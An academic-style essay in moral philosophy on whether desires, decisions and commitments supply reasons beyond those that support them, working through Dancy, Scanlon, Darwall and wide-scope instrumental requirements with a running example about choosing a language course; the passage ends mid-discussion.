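# Do adopted goals give reasons of their own, or do only the reasons behind them count?

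## The question and the distinctions it needs

Philosophers of practical reason, who study what counts for and against doing things, have long disagreed about whether having a goal affects what a person has reason to do. People usually have some reason for wanting something, deciding on it or committing themselves to it. Some philosophers think that wanting or willing something can itself give a person a reason she would otherwise lack. Others, Jonathan Dancy among the most thoroughgoing of them, think that only the original reasons for the goal count. These positions have roots in Hobbes, Hume and Kant, and they now apply to AI systems, which can come out of training with objectives that their developers did not intend.

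Suppose Mara has time for one evening course. She could learn Portuguese, which would let her talk to her brother's in-laws, or Polish, which would let her read her great-grandfather's letters. After thinking it over and asking people whose judgement she trusts, she concludes that she has equally good reasons for each. On Sunday night she decides on Portuguese. By Monday morning she has not yet paid a fee, bought a book or told anyone. What, if anything, has her decision changed about what she has reason to do?

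The dispute is about whether a decision gives a reason by itself, so it matters that Mara has not yet acted on hers. Decisions have consequences, and these can supply reasons on anybody's view. Chang (2013), in *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will*, describes someone who intends to go to the store and drives half-way there; she now has a reason to go on that she did not have at home. The philosopher Michael Bratman calls these "snowball effects". If Mara had already paid for the term, Portuguese would cost her less from here on than Polish would, and everyone in the debate can accept that as a reason.

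Chang, in *Voluntarist reasons and the sources of normativity*, says that a person's reasons have "run out" when they fail to settle what she should do. She thinks this happens in everyday choices, such as those about desserts and social invitations, as well as in larger ones about careers, children and whom to live with. Some philosophers deny that it ever happens; they think a reason that seems to run out is one that nobody has yet spelled out fully. When someone has sufficient reason for either of two options, it can seem that all she can do is pick one, as she would between two cans of soup.

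Two variants of the example will be useful later. In the first, a bare urge to recite the alphabet backwards comes to Mara unasked. Reciting it would not amuse her, she is not practising for anything, and she sees nothing to be said for it. This variant is modelled on Warren Quinn's well-known case of a man with a brute disposition to turn on radios. In the second, Mara has adopted the goal of petty revenge on a colleague who once mocked her accent, and she is going to leave him off the invitation to the office dinner. This would hurt him and do no good to anyone, including her, and she has no good reason to do it.

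### Kinds of reason

A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action or an attitude. For example, the fact that Portuguese would let Mara talk to her brother's in-laws is a normative reason for her to learn it. A motivating reason is a consideration that someone acts on, whether or not it is a good one. If Mara strikes her colleague from the list because he mocked her accent, his mockery is her motivating reason, although it does not favour what she does. A merely explanatory reason helps explain what someone did, but it neither favours the action nor is a consideration the person acted on. For example, Mara chose Portuguese because a song on the bus had put Lisbon in her head, though she never thought about the song.

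These are easy to confuse in English. Morauta (2010), in *In Defence of State-Based Reasons to Intend*, separates the claim that something is a reason for a person to act from the claim that it is the reason for which she acts. He warns that "the reason why" also covers mere causes, as when a woman is frolicking in the sea because she has had too much to drink. Logins, in *Normative Reasons*, gives a case much like Mara's. Two candidates for a job are equally skilful, and the person choosing selects one of them for that candidate's skills, but an unnoticed bias against the other explains the choice. The skills are the motivating reason, yet they cannot explain why this candidate got the job and the other did not. So whatever tipped Mara towards Portuguese need not have been a point in its favour, and the fact that something tipped her does not show that her reasons were unequal.

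The distinction also shows why Donald Davidson's account of reasons doesn't settle the main question. His influential 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" took an agent's reason to be a pair of mental states: a desire or something like one, and a belief about how to satisfy it. On this account Mara's goal is trivially part of her reason, but the account is about what moves people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) describes it as now a minority view even of that, and does not count goals, intentions or desires as motivating reasons. For example, Othello wants to kill Desdemona, but the reason for which he acts is her supposed infidelity. On either usage, it remains open whether anything speaks for the act. From here on, "reason" without an adjective means a normative reason.

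Normative reasons can favour attitudes as well as actions, and a reason for an attitude need not be a reason for the corresponding action. Suppose Mara will lie awake until she has settled on a language to learn. That gives her a reason to decide tonight to learn Portuguese, since deciding would let her sleep, but it gives her no reason to learn Portuguese. Morauta calls such reasons "state-based" and defends their existence against philosophers who think that only a reason to do something can be a reason to intend it. We can therefore ask separately whether having a goal gives Mara a reason to do what would achieve it and whether it gives her a reason to keep the goal.

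### Kinds of attitude

The word "goal" covers several states of mind. Davidson used "pro-attitude" as a catch-all term, and Esterhazy (2014), in *Reasons for Action*, quotes Davidson's list of what it includes: wantings and urges, but also moral views, aesthetic principles, economic prejudices and social conventions. Here, "internalised goal" means any desire, intention, decision or commitment that a person now has and that guides what she does, though these four still need separate definitions.

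A desire is a state of wanting something. Mara can want to learn both languages, and want one more than the other, without having settled on either. An intention is a state of being settled on doing something, so it would be odd for her to intend to take both courses when she knows she has time for only one. A decision is the event of forming an intention, usually after deliberation. Chang treats decisions and intentions together because she thinks the difference does not affect her argument.

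Commitment is the hardest of the four to define. In Chang's sense, it is something a person does by herself, towards another person or a project, as when a man resolves inwardly that a woman is "the one". It is not a promise, because a promise needs uptake by its recipient, whereas one can commit oneself to Brad Pitt, Chang remarks, while alone in one's living room. It is not a desire, because a middle-aged man may be committed to his morning calisthenics and have no wish to exercise. Nor is it an intention to do any particular thing, because someone can commit herself to a partner without deciding what specifically she will do for him. By these standards Mara's decision on Sunday night is not yet a commitment, since she may be taking up Portuguese to see how it goes.

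Chang adds that a correct account of commitment must explain why committed people have special reasons, such as a reason to give a kidney to a partner that they would not have for giving one to the barista. This requirement assumes from the start that committed people have such reasons, which matters to anyone who doubts that goals affect reasons. It is weaker than it sounds, though, because at that stage she leaves open how commitment explains these reasons.

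An answer for one of these attitudes need not hold for the others, mainly because people control them to different degrees. Mara cannot start wanting something just by deciding to. If desires give reasons, her urge to recite the alphabet may give her a reason to do it, but she cannot create such reasons at will. Her decisions, however, are up to her, so if decisions give reasons, it seems she could acquire a reason for her revenge merely by deciding on it. Philosophers call this bootstrapping, which means creating a reason just by adopting the attitude that the reason would support. One could therefore consistently hold that desires give reasons and decisions do not. Chang divides the cases differently. She denies that an intention to cut off one's thumb at noon is any reason to do it, and she doubts that desires can explain why we have reasons but thinks that commitments can.

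### What an attitude might do

Suppose a friend tells Mara that she should buy a Portuguese grammar book because she has decided to learn Portuguese. The friend's "because" could stand for any of five relations.

- The decision is itself a reason. The fact that Mara has decided counts in favour of buying the grammar, as one more consideration next to the in-laws.
- The decision is the source of a reason, that is, what makes some other fact count as one. Chang separates the two with the example of pain. That an experience is painful is a reason to avoid it, and it is a further question in virtue of what the painfulness has that standing. In Mara's case the reason might be the sound of the language, and her will might be what makes the sound a reason for her.
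- The decision is a condition under which another fact is a reason. Chang compares the principle that if you punch someone in the nose you have a reason to make amends. That the bookshop has the grammar at half price this week might be a reason for Mara to buy it, given that she is going to study the language.
- The decision is evidence of a reason. Darwall (2003), in *Desires, Reasons, and Causes*, points out that people sometimes find themselves with a desire and have lost track of what it rested on. If Mara has forgotten by March why she chose Portuguese, her having chosen it is some sign that there was something in its favour.
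- The decision brings a coherence requirement into play, of the kind that Way, in *Defending the Wide-Scope Approach to Instrumental Reason*, states as a choice: intend the necessary means, or else do not intend the end. Mara can satisfy it by buying the grammar if she needs one, or by dropping Portuguese.

Source and condition are the easiest of these to confuse, because in both cases Mara has a reason on Monday that she did not have on Sunday afternoon. If there was already a principle that people have reason to carry out harmless projects they have chosen, then her decision is a condition that meets the principle's terms, much as the punch does. A source, as Chang explains elsewhere, is what makes something normative in the first place, and bringing a particular reason under a general one does not identify it. A philosopher who says that decisions "create reasons" may mean either thing,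 but only the claim about source commits her to the will having a power of its own.

### Reasons of some weight

Mara can have a reason to do something even if it isn't what she ought to do. A pro tanto reason has some weight in favour of an action, but other reasons may outweigh it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a joke. The fact that it is funny is a reason to tell it, and the fact that it will embarrass someone is a reason not to. What one ought to do overall depends on how the two reasons compare.

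This is why the tie between the languages is such a sensitive test. If Mara's decision adds even a slight reason to learn Portuguese, it breaks the tie, and she ought, overall, to learn Portuguese. If it adds nothing, she can switch to Polish on Monday without going against the balance of her reasons. The tie has to be exact, because when two options are merely hard to compare, a small addition to one may not settle which she ought to choose. The revenge case is an insensitive test, because everyone can agree that Mara ought not to go through with it, whether her decision gave her a weak reason that the hurt to her colleague easily outweighs or no reason at all.

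Goals may also matter in ways other than adding weight to an option. Joseph Raz describes "exclusionary" reasons, which are reasons not to act on certain other reasons. A decision might similarly exclude the case for Polish from consideration without strengthening the case for Portuguese.

### The main answers

On the desire-based view, at least some reasons come from what the agent desires. In Mark Schroeder's example, the fact that there will be dancing at a party is a reason for Ronnie to go because Ronnie wants to dance. Voluntarists think that an act of will can itself make something a reason. Chang holds a restricted version, on which it can do so only when the reasons that do not depend on the will do not settle what to do. Darwall thinks that a person's desires and convictions can carry weight of their own, which comes from her dignity and integrity as an individual.

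In *Are Intentions Reasons?* (2010), John Broome answers no. Philosophers who agree with him can still say that a person who intends an end but refuses the means is incoherent. Stephen White argues in *Intention and Prediction in Means End Reasoning* (2020) that reasons to take the means come from the independent reasons or values that support the end, and that these are reasons to take the means for the sake of that end.

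Parfit (2001) contrasts desire-based theories of reasons with value-based ones, which hold that reasons come from what is worthwhile about an action or its object. T. M. Scanlon, who is on the value-based side, maintains in his *Précis of what we owe to each other* that desires almost never provide reasons in the way people commonly suppose. Dancy goes further in *Practical Reality* (2000), claiming that the fact that someone desires something is never itself a reason for her to do anything.

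## Dancy's case that a desire adds nothing to the reasons behind it

In the second chapter of *Practical Reality* (2000), Dancy argues that wanting something is never itself a reason to do it. He is arguing against a thesis that philosophers associate with Hume, that every normative reason is grounded in some desire of the agent's. Darwall, who accepts much of Dancy's argument but rejects its conclusion, quotes the formulation that Dancy attacks. It holds that a fact is a reason for someone to do something because, given that fact, doing it would help to bring about or keep going something the person actually desires. On this view, the fact that a grammar book explains Portuguese verbs clearly is a reason for Mara to buy it because she wants to speak Portuguese and such a book would help her.

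According to the Humean thesis, all reasons come from desires, whereas the desire-based view requires only that some do. Someone could therefore refute the Humean thesis without refuting the desire-based view, but Dancy wants to refute both.

Dancy acknowledges that one quick objection to the Humean thesis fails. Humeans agree that wanting to learn Portuguese is no reason to learn Portuguese; they think a desire gives reasons to do whatever would serve its object. The objection is that if the desire gives Mara no reason to learn the language, it can't give her a reason to buy the book either. But this only denies the Humean claim that reasons for the means come from wanting the end. Dancy needs premises of his own, and Darwall notes that he does not try to find ones that a Humean would grant. His argument may show someone who is undecided that there is a coherent and attractive picture on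 which desires contribute nothing, but a convinced Humean will object at the first step.

### How a desire passes reasons on

The first step is that a desire is generally a response to a perceived reason. Mara wants to learn Portuguese because she thinks it would be good to talk to her brother's in-laws. If someone asked why she wanted to learn it, she would tell them about the in-laws. She would not expect to be asked why she wanted something she saw no point in. The reason is called "perceived" because she could be wrong about it. If the in-laws speak only Spanish, she has been responding to a reason that does not exist.

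Dancy's second step is that such a desire adds no reason to those behind it. Shemmer (2013), in *Self-Governance, Reasons and Self-Determination*, quotes his summary that desires are held for reasons, "which they can transmit but to which they cannot add". Tanyi (2006), in *An Essay on the Desire-Based Reasons Model*, gives the example of someone who loves climbing for the air, the landscape and the excitement. These are her reasons to climb, and her love of climbing is not a further one. Similarly, suppose Mara lists everything in favour of learning Portuguese, including the in-laws. If she wants to learn it because of them, adding "I want to" to the list would count them twice.

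Tanyi separates this claim, which is about doing the thing desired, from a second claim about doing what would help one to do it. Dancy thinks that if Mara's desire adds nothing to her reasons for learning Portuguese, it also adds nothing to her reasons for buying the grammar book. The in-laws are a reason to learn the language, and the language is easier to learn with the book, so they are also a reason to buy it. Her desire may be how she comes to see this, but the in-laws give both reasons their weight. If the in-laws speak Spanish instead, they give her no reason to buy the book, however much she wants to learn Portuguese.

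Dancy supports the claim about means with the example of someone who has some desire to do a shameful act that would immediately end their marriage. It seems perverse to him that this desire should give them a good reason to take steps towards an act they have every reason not to perform. It does seem perverse, but the example has the same weakness as Mara's revenge, since a Humean can say that we mistake a very slight reason for none.

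### Inclinations and urges

Some desires don't fit the description so far, because people sometimes want things more than they have reason to, or for no reason at all. Dancy divides these desires into inclinations and urges.

An inclination rests on reasons to some extent, but they are not conclusive reasons for acting. Conclusive reasons would support doing the thing, or intending to do it, and not merely wanting to. Suppose that on a sunny day Mara would like to leave work early and sit in the park. The sun is a reason to go, but her unfinished work is a stronger reason to stay. Her inclination carries whatever weight the sun has, and being inclined to go does not add to it. If she wants to go much more than the sun warrants, the extra strength of her desire still gives her no reason to go, because nothing in favour of going corresponds to it.

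An urge, in Dancy's sense, does not respond to reasons at all. Some of what people ordinarily call urges do respond to reasons, and he counts these as inclinations. He says that once we can see no reason to which an urge responds, it is hard to maintain that we still have a reason to act on it. Mara's impulse to recite the alphabet backwards is an urge in this sense. She sees nothing in favour of doing so, so the impulse passes on no reason, and Dancy thinks it gives her none of its own.

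People do sometimes have a reason to give in to an urge. If Mara's impulse to recite the alphabet distracts her until she acts on it, she has a reason to recite it, because she could then get back to what she was doing. Tanyi holds that the urge does not provide this reason, and that it is a reason to get rid of the urge by whatever means will work. A phone call from a friend might do as well as the recitation. An itch or a noisy tap can give someone the same kind of reason, and nobody would conclude that a tap is a source of reasons in the way a Humean thinks desires are. Tanyi treats bare hunger, the direct impulse to eat, in the same way. The desire to eat a good dinner rests on the pleasure of eating it, but we simply find the underlying impulse in ourselves. Our reasons to satisfy that impulse are the pleasure of the meal and the fact that we can't get on with our lives without eating.

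With these cases in place, the argument has the following shape.

1. Any desire rests on reasons wholly, partly or not at all.
2. So far as it rests on reasons, those reasons are all that it brings in favour of acting.
3. So far as it does not rest on reasons, it brings nothing in favour of acting.
4. Therefore, the fact that someone desires something is never itself a reason for her to act.

Dancy's conclusion is much stronger than the denial of the Humean thesis. To refute the Humean, he would need only one reason that does not depend on a desire, and the in-laws might be enough. But he also denies that the fact that Mara wants to speak to them is a further reason for her to do so. Darwall calls desire "normatively transparent" on Dancy's view. A desire is connected to a reason only as a way of registering it or as a result of having registered it.

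In this form, the argument does not strictly need the claim that desires are generally responses to reasons, because steps 2 and 3 together cover every desire. The general claim matters because it keeps the class of urges, the desires that rest on no reasons, small, and this makes step 3 easier to accept. If nearly all desires rest on reasons, the exceptions look like oddities, and it is easy to accept that they have no authority over us. If many ordinary desires rested on nothing, step 3 would be the very claim that Humeans deny, and Dancy would have done little to support it beyond saying that it is hard to believe otherwise.

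Tanyi tries to show that few desires are held for no reason. People often say that they did something because they just felt like it, which sounds as if they had no reason. He imagines flying to Oxford for Sunday brunch at Christ Church and telling his astonished friends just that. He could have told them that the college is beautiful, that it is a fashionable place for Sunday lunch and that he can afford the trip, but he says he felt like it to avoid an awkward conversation. He also concedes that people need not have a reason in mind when they desire something, or even be able to give one straight away. This makes the premise more believable but harder to test. If a person can always discover a reason later, after enough reflection or even psychiatric treatment, it is unclear what would count as a desire without one, apart from urges that the person finds alien.

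Dancy has another argument, which he takes from Brad Hooker, about whether we ever have a reason to keep a desire. Parfit gives a different version of it.

### Mara's choice

Mara's reasons for learning Portuguese and Polish are equally strong. Suppose she wants to learn both, Portuguese because of her in-laws and Polish because of her great-grandfather's letters. Each desire passes on the weight of the reason behind it, so the two are still level. Now suppose she wants to learn Portuguese a little more. If that is because she has noticed something further in its favour, the reasons were never equal. If she has noticed nothing further and simply wants it more, the extra wanting is a surplus, like her longing for the park, and on Dancy's view it doesn't break the tie.

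Many people will find this hard to accept. In an example of Raz's, a hungry man could eat a banana or an equally good pear, and he wants the banana. It seems natural to say that he has more reason to take the banana. Tanyi considers whether the strength of a desire could tip the balance, on three accounts of what that strength is. If a strong desire is one that would be more pleasant to satisfy, the reason is the pleasure, not the desire. If it is one for which the person would give up a great deal, how much she should give up depends on the reasons for having the desire. He finds the third account, that a strong desire simply moves a person more, harder to dismiss. He imagines a brilliant young pianist who is bored by the piano and longs to be a philosopher, although he knows that his talent gives him better reasons to stay with music. Tanyi is unwilling to say that the strength of this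 longing should count for nothing.

His solution is to let the extra pull count when some higher reason gives it a role. With the pear and the banana, that reason might be the value of living spontaneously, and in the choice of a career it might be self-realisation. When someone must choose whether to save one drowning stranger or two, no such reason applies, so her inclination is irrelevant. On this view, the desire makes no contribution of its own, because its role depends on reasons that do not come from desires. However, Tanyi's later paper *Desires as additional reasons* (2011) concludes that this response answers the objection only partially, or not at all, depending on how much weight one gives the counterexamples.

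Even where the response works, it concedes that if spontaneity is worth having and Mara wants Portuguese slightly more, her stronger desire affects what she has most reason to do. A defender of Dancy can still say that her desire is not itself a reason, but a condition under which other reasons apply. But the defender can no longer say that her reasons are the same as they would be if she wanted the two languages equally.

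Dancy later argues, in *Enticing reasons* (2004), that some reasons never contribute to what a person ought to do, which complicates the test in another way. Robertson (2008), in *Not So Enticing Reasons*, presents this as a challenge to the common view that one ought to do whatever one has most reason to do. One has an enticing reason to take an option when it would be fun or pleasant, and such a reason can make the option attractive without requiring one to take it. If the Portuguese class is likely to be slightly more fun, that could make Portuguese more inviting and still leave Mara entirely free to learn Polish. So a slight additional reason on one side of a tie settles what she ought to do only if it is not merely enticing. The fun is a feature of the class, so this example does not show that desires give reasons. But someone who thinks they do could make the more modest claim that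 desires give only enticing reasons.

Dancy's argument is about desires, and Mara's decision on Sunday night has to be considered separately. If the decision only transmits the reasons she already had, her options remain tied. A voluntarist will say that it does more, and Dancy's argument doesn't rule this out.

### Why desires stay in the background

When Mara deliberates, she thinks about the in-laws, the letters, the fees and the bus times. She doesn't ordinarily think about her own desires. Darwall says that desires are "backgrounded" in practical reasoning, a term he takes from Philip Pettit and Michael Smith, and he compares them with beliefs. Someone working out when to leave the house reasons that the class starts at seven and the bus takes half an hour. She has to believe that the class starts at seven to reason this way, but she reasons from the starting time, not from her belief.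 Similarly, Mara's desire to talk to the in-laws gets her thinking about Portuguese, but she thinks about talking to them, not about her desire.

This fits Dancy's view well. If the fact that someone wanted something were an important reason, it would be strange for careful deliberators to leave it out so often. But this is not decisive. People do consider their desires when these conflict, or when a craving is strong enough to be a nuisance. More importantly, a Humean can accept everything in the last paragraph. Darwall points out that Smith, a Humean about motivation, also takes the reasons on which people act to be considerations that they regard as favouring the action. A Humean about normative reasons can say that Mara rightly looks at the in-laws and not at her desire, but that the in-laws matter to her choice because of her desire.

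Dancy makes a similar claim about motivating reasons. He agrees that a desire must be part of whatever led a person to act, but he denies that the desire is what motivated her. On his account, to desire something is to be motivated, and what motivates her is the consideration in light of which she acts. Darwall thinks Dancy's dispute with Smith over this is partly verbal, since Smith uses "motivating reason" for the psychological state that explains the action and Dancy uses it for the person's reason. The one real difference he sees is that Smith identifies having a desire with having a goal, and it seems possible for something to behave in a goal-directed way without doing anything for a reason. Darwall thinks that to make sense of behaviour as an action, we have to suppose that the agent took something to be a reason for it.

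Dancy's *Practical Shape* (2018) extends this picture to reasoning in general. According to a review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, he thinks that reasoning goes from considerations to the action or belief that they favour, or appear to favour, and he gives up the idea that practical reasoning is a kind of inference from premises to a conclusion. The "practical shape" of a situation is how the considerations relevant to someone's choice fit together, and reasoning well means recognising that shape and responding to it. On this account, Mara can reason straight from the in-laws and the letters to enrolling, without noting what she wants. The account does not by itself prove that a desire cannot be among the relevant considerations, so Dancy still needs the argument about transmission.

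### Scanlon's kindred view

Scanlon came to a similar position after changing his mind. Copp and Sobel's *Desires, Motives, and Reasons* (2002) reports that he once thought it unproblematic that people have a reason to do what would satisfy their desires. He also thought that the idea of a desire was clearer than that of a reason and could help to explain it. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he says this got things "almost exactly backward".

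He now explains desire in terms of reasons. To desire something, in what he calls the directed-attention sense, is to have one's attention drawn insistently to considerations that seem to count in favour of it. Someone who wants a new computer keeps noticing what the new one could do. If she would benefit from having it, those benefits are her reason to buy it. If she would not, she has no reason to buy it, except perhaps that buying it would stop the nagging thoughts. In that case the reason comes from the relief, as in Dancy's treatment of urges.

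This gives Scanlon a stronger basis than Dancy has for the first step of the transmission argument. Dancy says that desires are in general responses to perceived reasons, while Scanlon makes the appearance of a reason part of what a desire is. Because an appearance can be wrong, Scanlon thinks a rational person should bring her desires into line with her judgements about reasons rather than infer her reasons from her desires.

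Copp and Sobel think Scanlon's account makes desire too intellectual. Infants and pets have desires, though they presumably have no thoughts about what counts in favour of what. Copp and Sobel also describe a vain man who walks out of his way to a newsstand where he can see himself in a mirror. He wants to look at himself but would sincerely deny that he sees any reason to. If examples like these are genuine desires, then desire doesn't by its nature involve an apparent reason. This is less of a problem for Dancy than for Scanlon, because Dancy claims only that desires generally respond to reasons.

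Their other objection also threatens Dancy. If I would like some coffee ice cream, I seem to have a reason to eat some. Scanlon says the reason is that I would enjoy it, and that my wanting it is at most evidence of this. Copp and Sobel ask what enjoyment is. If it is just a particular tingle, it is hard to see why anyone has a reason to bring it about, since some people might prefer another tingle. If it is a tingle that one likes, then the reason depends on an attitude very like a desire after all. I think they are right that enjoyment involves some such attitude, or at least that the burden of proof is on anyone who denies it. But liking an experience while it lasts is different from wanting it beforehand. Tanyi, who is on Scanlon's side here, cites evidence that liking and wanting are distinct processes in the brain. A person can want ice cream that she will not like, and then it is doubtful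 whether her wanting it gives her any reason to eat it. So the objection may show that some attitudes help to create reasons, but it does not show that desires for things we do not yet have are among them.

Scanlon's "almost never" allows for exceptions. He accepts that an unmotivated whim, such as stopping to smell a rose because one feels like it, might provide a minor reason of its own, but he treats such cases as trivial and says that whims are not desires in the ordinary sense. Copp and Sobel reply that the desire for ice cream is as good a reason as the desire to smell the rose. Dancy cannot allow even this exception. He would have to say either that the rose is a reason to stop because of its scent, or that there is no reason to stop.

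### Darwall's reply

Darwall used to agree with Dancy. In his book *Impartial Reason* (1983), he held that facts about a person's actual desires, preferences and convictions give her no additional reasons. He still rejects the Humean thesis and still thinks desires generally rest on reasons, but he no longer accepts the comparison between desire and belief.

Darwall thinks the comparison holds completely for belief. If there is no reason to believe something, my believing it doesn't supply one, and if there is a reason, my believing it doesn't supply another. At most, my belief can be a sign of evidence I have forgotten. If desires were the same, the transmission argument would be sound. Darwall thinks they are different because a person's point of view has a different role in each case. When I am deciding what to believe, my point of view is one perspective on the world, and I can discount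 it if I have grounds to think it misleading. When I am deciding what to do, it is the standpoint from which I lead my life, and it helps to make me the particular person I am. I can be true to it or fail to be, which is different from getting something right about the world.

Darwall begins with a moral conviction, since Dancy treats convictions as he treats desires. A woman very early in pregnancy believes that abortion is tantamount to murder. Having the child will cause her serious hardship, which she does not think justifies an abortion, but she is wavering because her will is weak. She asks advice from someone who thinks that abortion at this stage is permissible. The adviser respectfully explains why, but she remains convinced that it is wrong. Darwall asks whether the adviser would be wrong to tell her that, if she really feels that way, she shouldn't have the abortion. He can't see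 why, because her integrity is at stake. The fact that she has this deep conviction therefore gives her a further reason, beyond any that the conviction responds to.

The case is a good test because the adviser disagrees with the woman. The adviser thinks her conviction is mistaken, and so sees no sound moral reason behind it. If the conviction still counts in favour of her not having the abortion, it must count because she holds it.

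Dancy can explain some cases of this kind without granting that an attitude gives a reason. He defines hypocrisy as believing that others should do something while being unwilling to do it oneself, and he thinks the wrong lies in the combination. A hypocrite can put things right by acting as she thinks others should or by ceasing to think that they should, so her belief gives her no reason to act. Darwall accepts this about hypocrisy but denies that it covers the pregnant woman. He restricts his claim to cases where no timely change of conviction is expected and there are no moral reasons against the action. He is less sure why integrity should differ from hypocrisy. He suggests that integrity essentially concerns a belief about oneself, or that hypocrisy is really a kind of false self-presentation, which a person can always correct by changing what she says. He finds a precedent for his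 position in the eighteenth-century moralist Richard Price, who distinguished what it is right for someone to do, regardless of her opinions, from what she ought to do given what she sincerely believes.

The first of Darwall's restrictions cannot support much by itself. If the woman will not change her mind in time, she can avoid the bad combination only by not having the abortion. But a person who cannot give up a false belief in time does not gain evidence for what follows from it. The difference between the two cases has to come from the value of integrity. A defender of Dancy can reply that the woman's reason is that having the abortion would betray what she believes, which is a fact about the act. Her conviction is only a condition of the act's being a betrayal. Darwall leaves himself open to this reply by tracing the weight of convictions to a person's dignity and integrity.

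Accepting the answer means conceding most of what he wants. If it is right, the woman has a reason that she would not have if she thought differently, and her conviction was not a response to that reason. Dancy can still claim that the conviction is not itself the reason, but he cannot also claim that all her reasons were already there for her to recognize when she formed it.

Darwall's other example is a one-year-old who doesn't want to eat something healthy. Her parents may reasonably give her not wanting it no weight in itself. She may be responding to a good reason, but her not wanting the food isn't one. Darwall adds that they may sometimes treat her will as though it already deserved respect, to help her grow into someone whose will does. When she is an adult, her wishes do have weight of their own for her parents, and they settle matters like what she eats. The reasons to eat vegetables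 may not have changed, but she can now claim respect from other people for what she wants.

Dancy anticipates this case in a footnote. He allows that concern for a person's autonomy might make her desires a source of reasons for others, but says such reasons "are hardly at issue in my own case". Respect for Mara's autonomy may give her brother a reason not to enrol her in Polish against her will, but it does not follow that Mara herself has any reason to learn Portuguese.

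Darwall answers that these reasons are often at issue in one's own case. Suppose the daughter is now middle-aged and her parents are still trying to get her to eat her broccoli. She might well think that her not wanting to is a reason for them to let her leave it, and she might also think it is a reason to let herself leave it. Giving in to her parents at this point could be a failure to respect herself as their equal. Darwall generalises from this to personal values, preferences and desires, though he says the details vary. He thinks that giving weight to my preferences because they are mine is a way of respecting myself as an independent person, and he argues for this at more length in *Because I Want It* (2001).

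The example is persuasive about deferring to other people, but it supports the general claim less well. The daughter's self-respect is in question because her parents are pressing her. Suppose instead that she is alone in her kitchen, doesn't mind the taste, and would just rather not have broccoli tonight. If she eats it anyway because it is good for her, it is hard to see how she has failed to respect herself. We can vary Mara's case in the same way. If her brother rings on Monday to insist on Polish without giving her a new reason, her desire to learn Portuguese may be a reason to stand firm. If nobody rings and she drifts towards Polish by herself, her new preference is as much hers as the old one was.

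Dancy answered Darwall and four other critics in his *Reply to my critics* (2003), in the same symposium. He and Darwall rely on premises that neither can get from the other. Dancy has to defend the parallel with belief in cases involving a person's integrity or self-respect, and to show that any reasons in those cases are facts about what she would be doing, with her attitudes only a condition. Darwall has to show that a person's desires carry weight in her own deliberation even when nobody is trying to overrule them. Against the Humeans, Dancy needs the further claim that a desire with no reason behind it gives no reason at all. Shemmer objects that Dancy reaches this claim by assuming, without argument, that a desire cannot give someone a reason to keep that desire.

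## How a goal can matter without being a reason

If Dancy is right, Mara's wish for revenge gives her no reason to act on it. To keep her colleague away from the office dinner, she has to remove his name from the guest list before the invitations go out on Thursday. Suppose she knows this and still intends to snub him, but doesn't intend to remove his name. She seems irrational, but not because she is ignoring a good reason to remove it, since she has none.

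People can make the same mistake about harmless ends. Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, imagines a woman who has resolved to buy a car and knows she can't buy it without making an offer. Asked when she will make one, she says she never intends to. Something is wrong with her whether or not the car is worth buying. Rippon (2011), in *In Defense of the Wide-Scope Instrumental Principle*, calls people "clever" if they take the means to ends they have no reason to pursue, and "obtuse" if they have such ends but don't take the means. The clever people seem more rational, and anyone who denies that goals give reasons has to explain why.

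### Narrow and wide requirements

The usual explanation is that the obtuse person's attitudes do not fit together. Philosophers express this as a coherence requirement, and a lot depends on how they word it. Let E be something a person intends, and M a step that she must take to achieve it. The requirement could take either of these forms:

- Narrow reading: if you intend E, you ought to take M.
- Wide reading: you ought: if you intend E, take M.

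On the narrow reading, the "ought" applies only to taking the means M, and it holds whenever someone intends the end E. Mara intends to snub her colleague, and to do so she has to strike his name from the list. This reading therefore implies that she ought to strike it, which is false. On the wide reading, the "ought" applies to the whole conditional, so Mara ought not to intend the snub while leaving his name on the list. She can comply by striking the name or by giving up the snub, so it does not follow that she ought to strike it.

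Rippon compares this with a point about necessity. It is necessarily true that if the cat is on the mat, something is on the mat. But even when the cat is on the mat, it is not necessarily true that something is on the mat, because the cat could have been in the garden.

The narrow reading could be weakened so that intending E gives a person only some reason to take M. Way objects that this version no longer explains what is wrong with being obtuse, because people constantly fail to do things they have some reason to do, and usually this isn't irrational. The weaker version would also let Mara bootstrap a reason for her revenge.

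Broome gives a more exact version of the wide requirement in *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?* (2005). Suppose a person intends an end, believes it will come about only if a certain means does, and believes the means will come about only if she intends it. If she keeps the end and both beliefs, rationality requires her to intend the means. Broome shows why the last belief matters with the example of the Queen, who intends to catch a plane at ten and has to be awake at six. She will be awake anyway, because she gets up at five to feed the corgis, so she can be perfectly rational without intending to be awake at six. The requirement also depends on what the person believes about the means, not on what is true. If Mara wrongly thinks the invitations go out on Friday, missing Thursday hurts her plan but doesn't show that she is irrational.

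Way lists both Dancy and Darwall as defenders of the wide reading. They can therefore agree about what is wrong with the woman who will not make an offer for the car, even though they disagree about whether desires and convictions carry weight of their own.

### Advice about worthless ends

People often give advice on how to pursue ends they think worthless. Suppose Mara tells a friend about her plan, and the friend says, "If you're going to leave him out, you ought to take him off the list by Thursday." This is good advice, yet the friend thinks Mara has no reason at all to take him off the list. On the narrow reading, the friend could not consistently think this, because Mara does intend the snub and the friend has just told her what she ought to do in that case.

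Dancy applies the wide reading to advice of this kind. The friend is warning Mara against the combination of being set on the snub and letting Thursday pass. She can also say, without contradiction, that Mara ought to drop the idea. So giving such advice, even when it is good advice, does not commit us to thinking that Mara's goal gives her a reason.

On an even simpler account, the friend may only be explaining what the snub would take, as a locksmith might explain how to open a certain door. In that case her "ought" expresses no requirement on Mara, wide or narrow. This would suit Dancy equally well. The example is therefore better as a defence against the desire-based view than as evidence for the wide reading.

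### Giving up the end

The main objection to the wide reading is that it makes coherence too easy. Suppose that on Monday Mara intends to learn Portuguese, finds that she would have to buy a grammar book, and drops Portuguese. On Tuesday she intends to get fit, finds that she would have to get up early, and drops that too. She never intends an end while refusing the means, because she gives up each end as soon as she learns what it requires. Rippon discusses a man who behaves like this, in an objection he draws from the philosopher Niko Kolodny. The man always complies with the wide requirement, but he hardly reasons well about means and ends.

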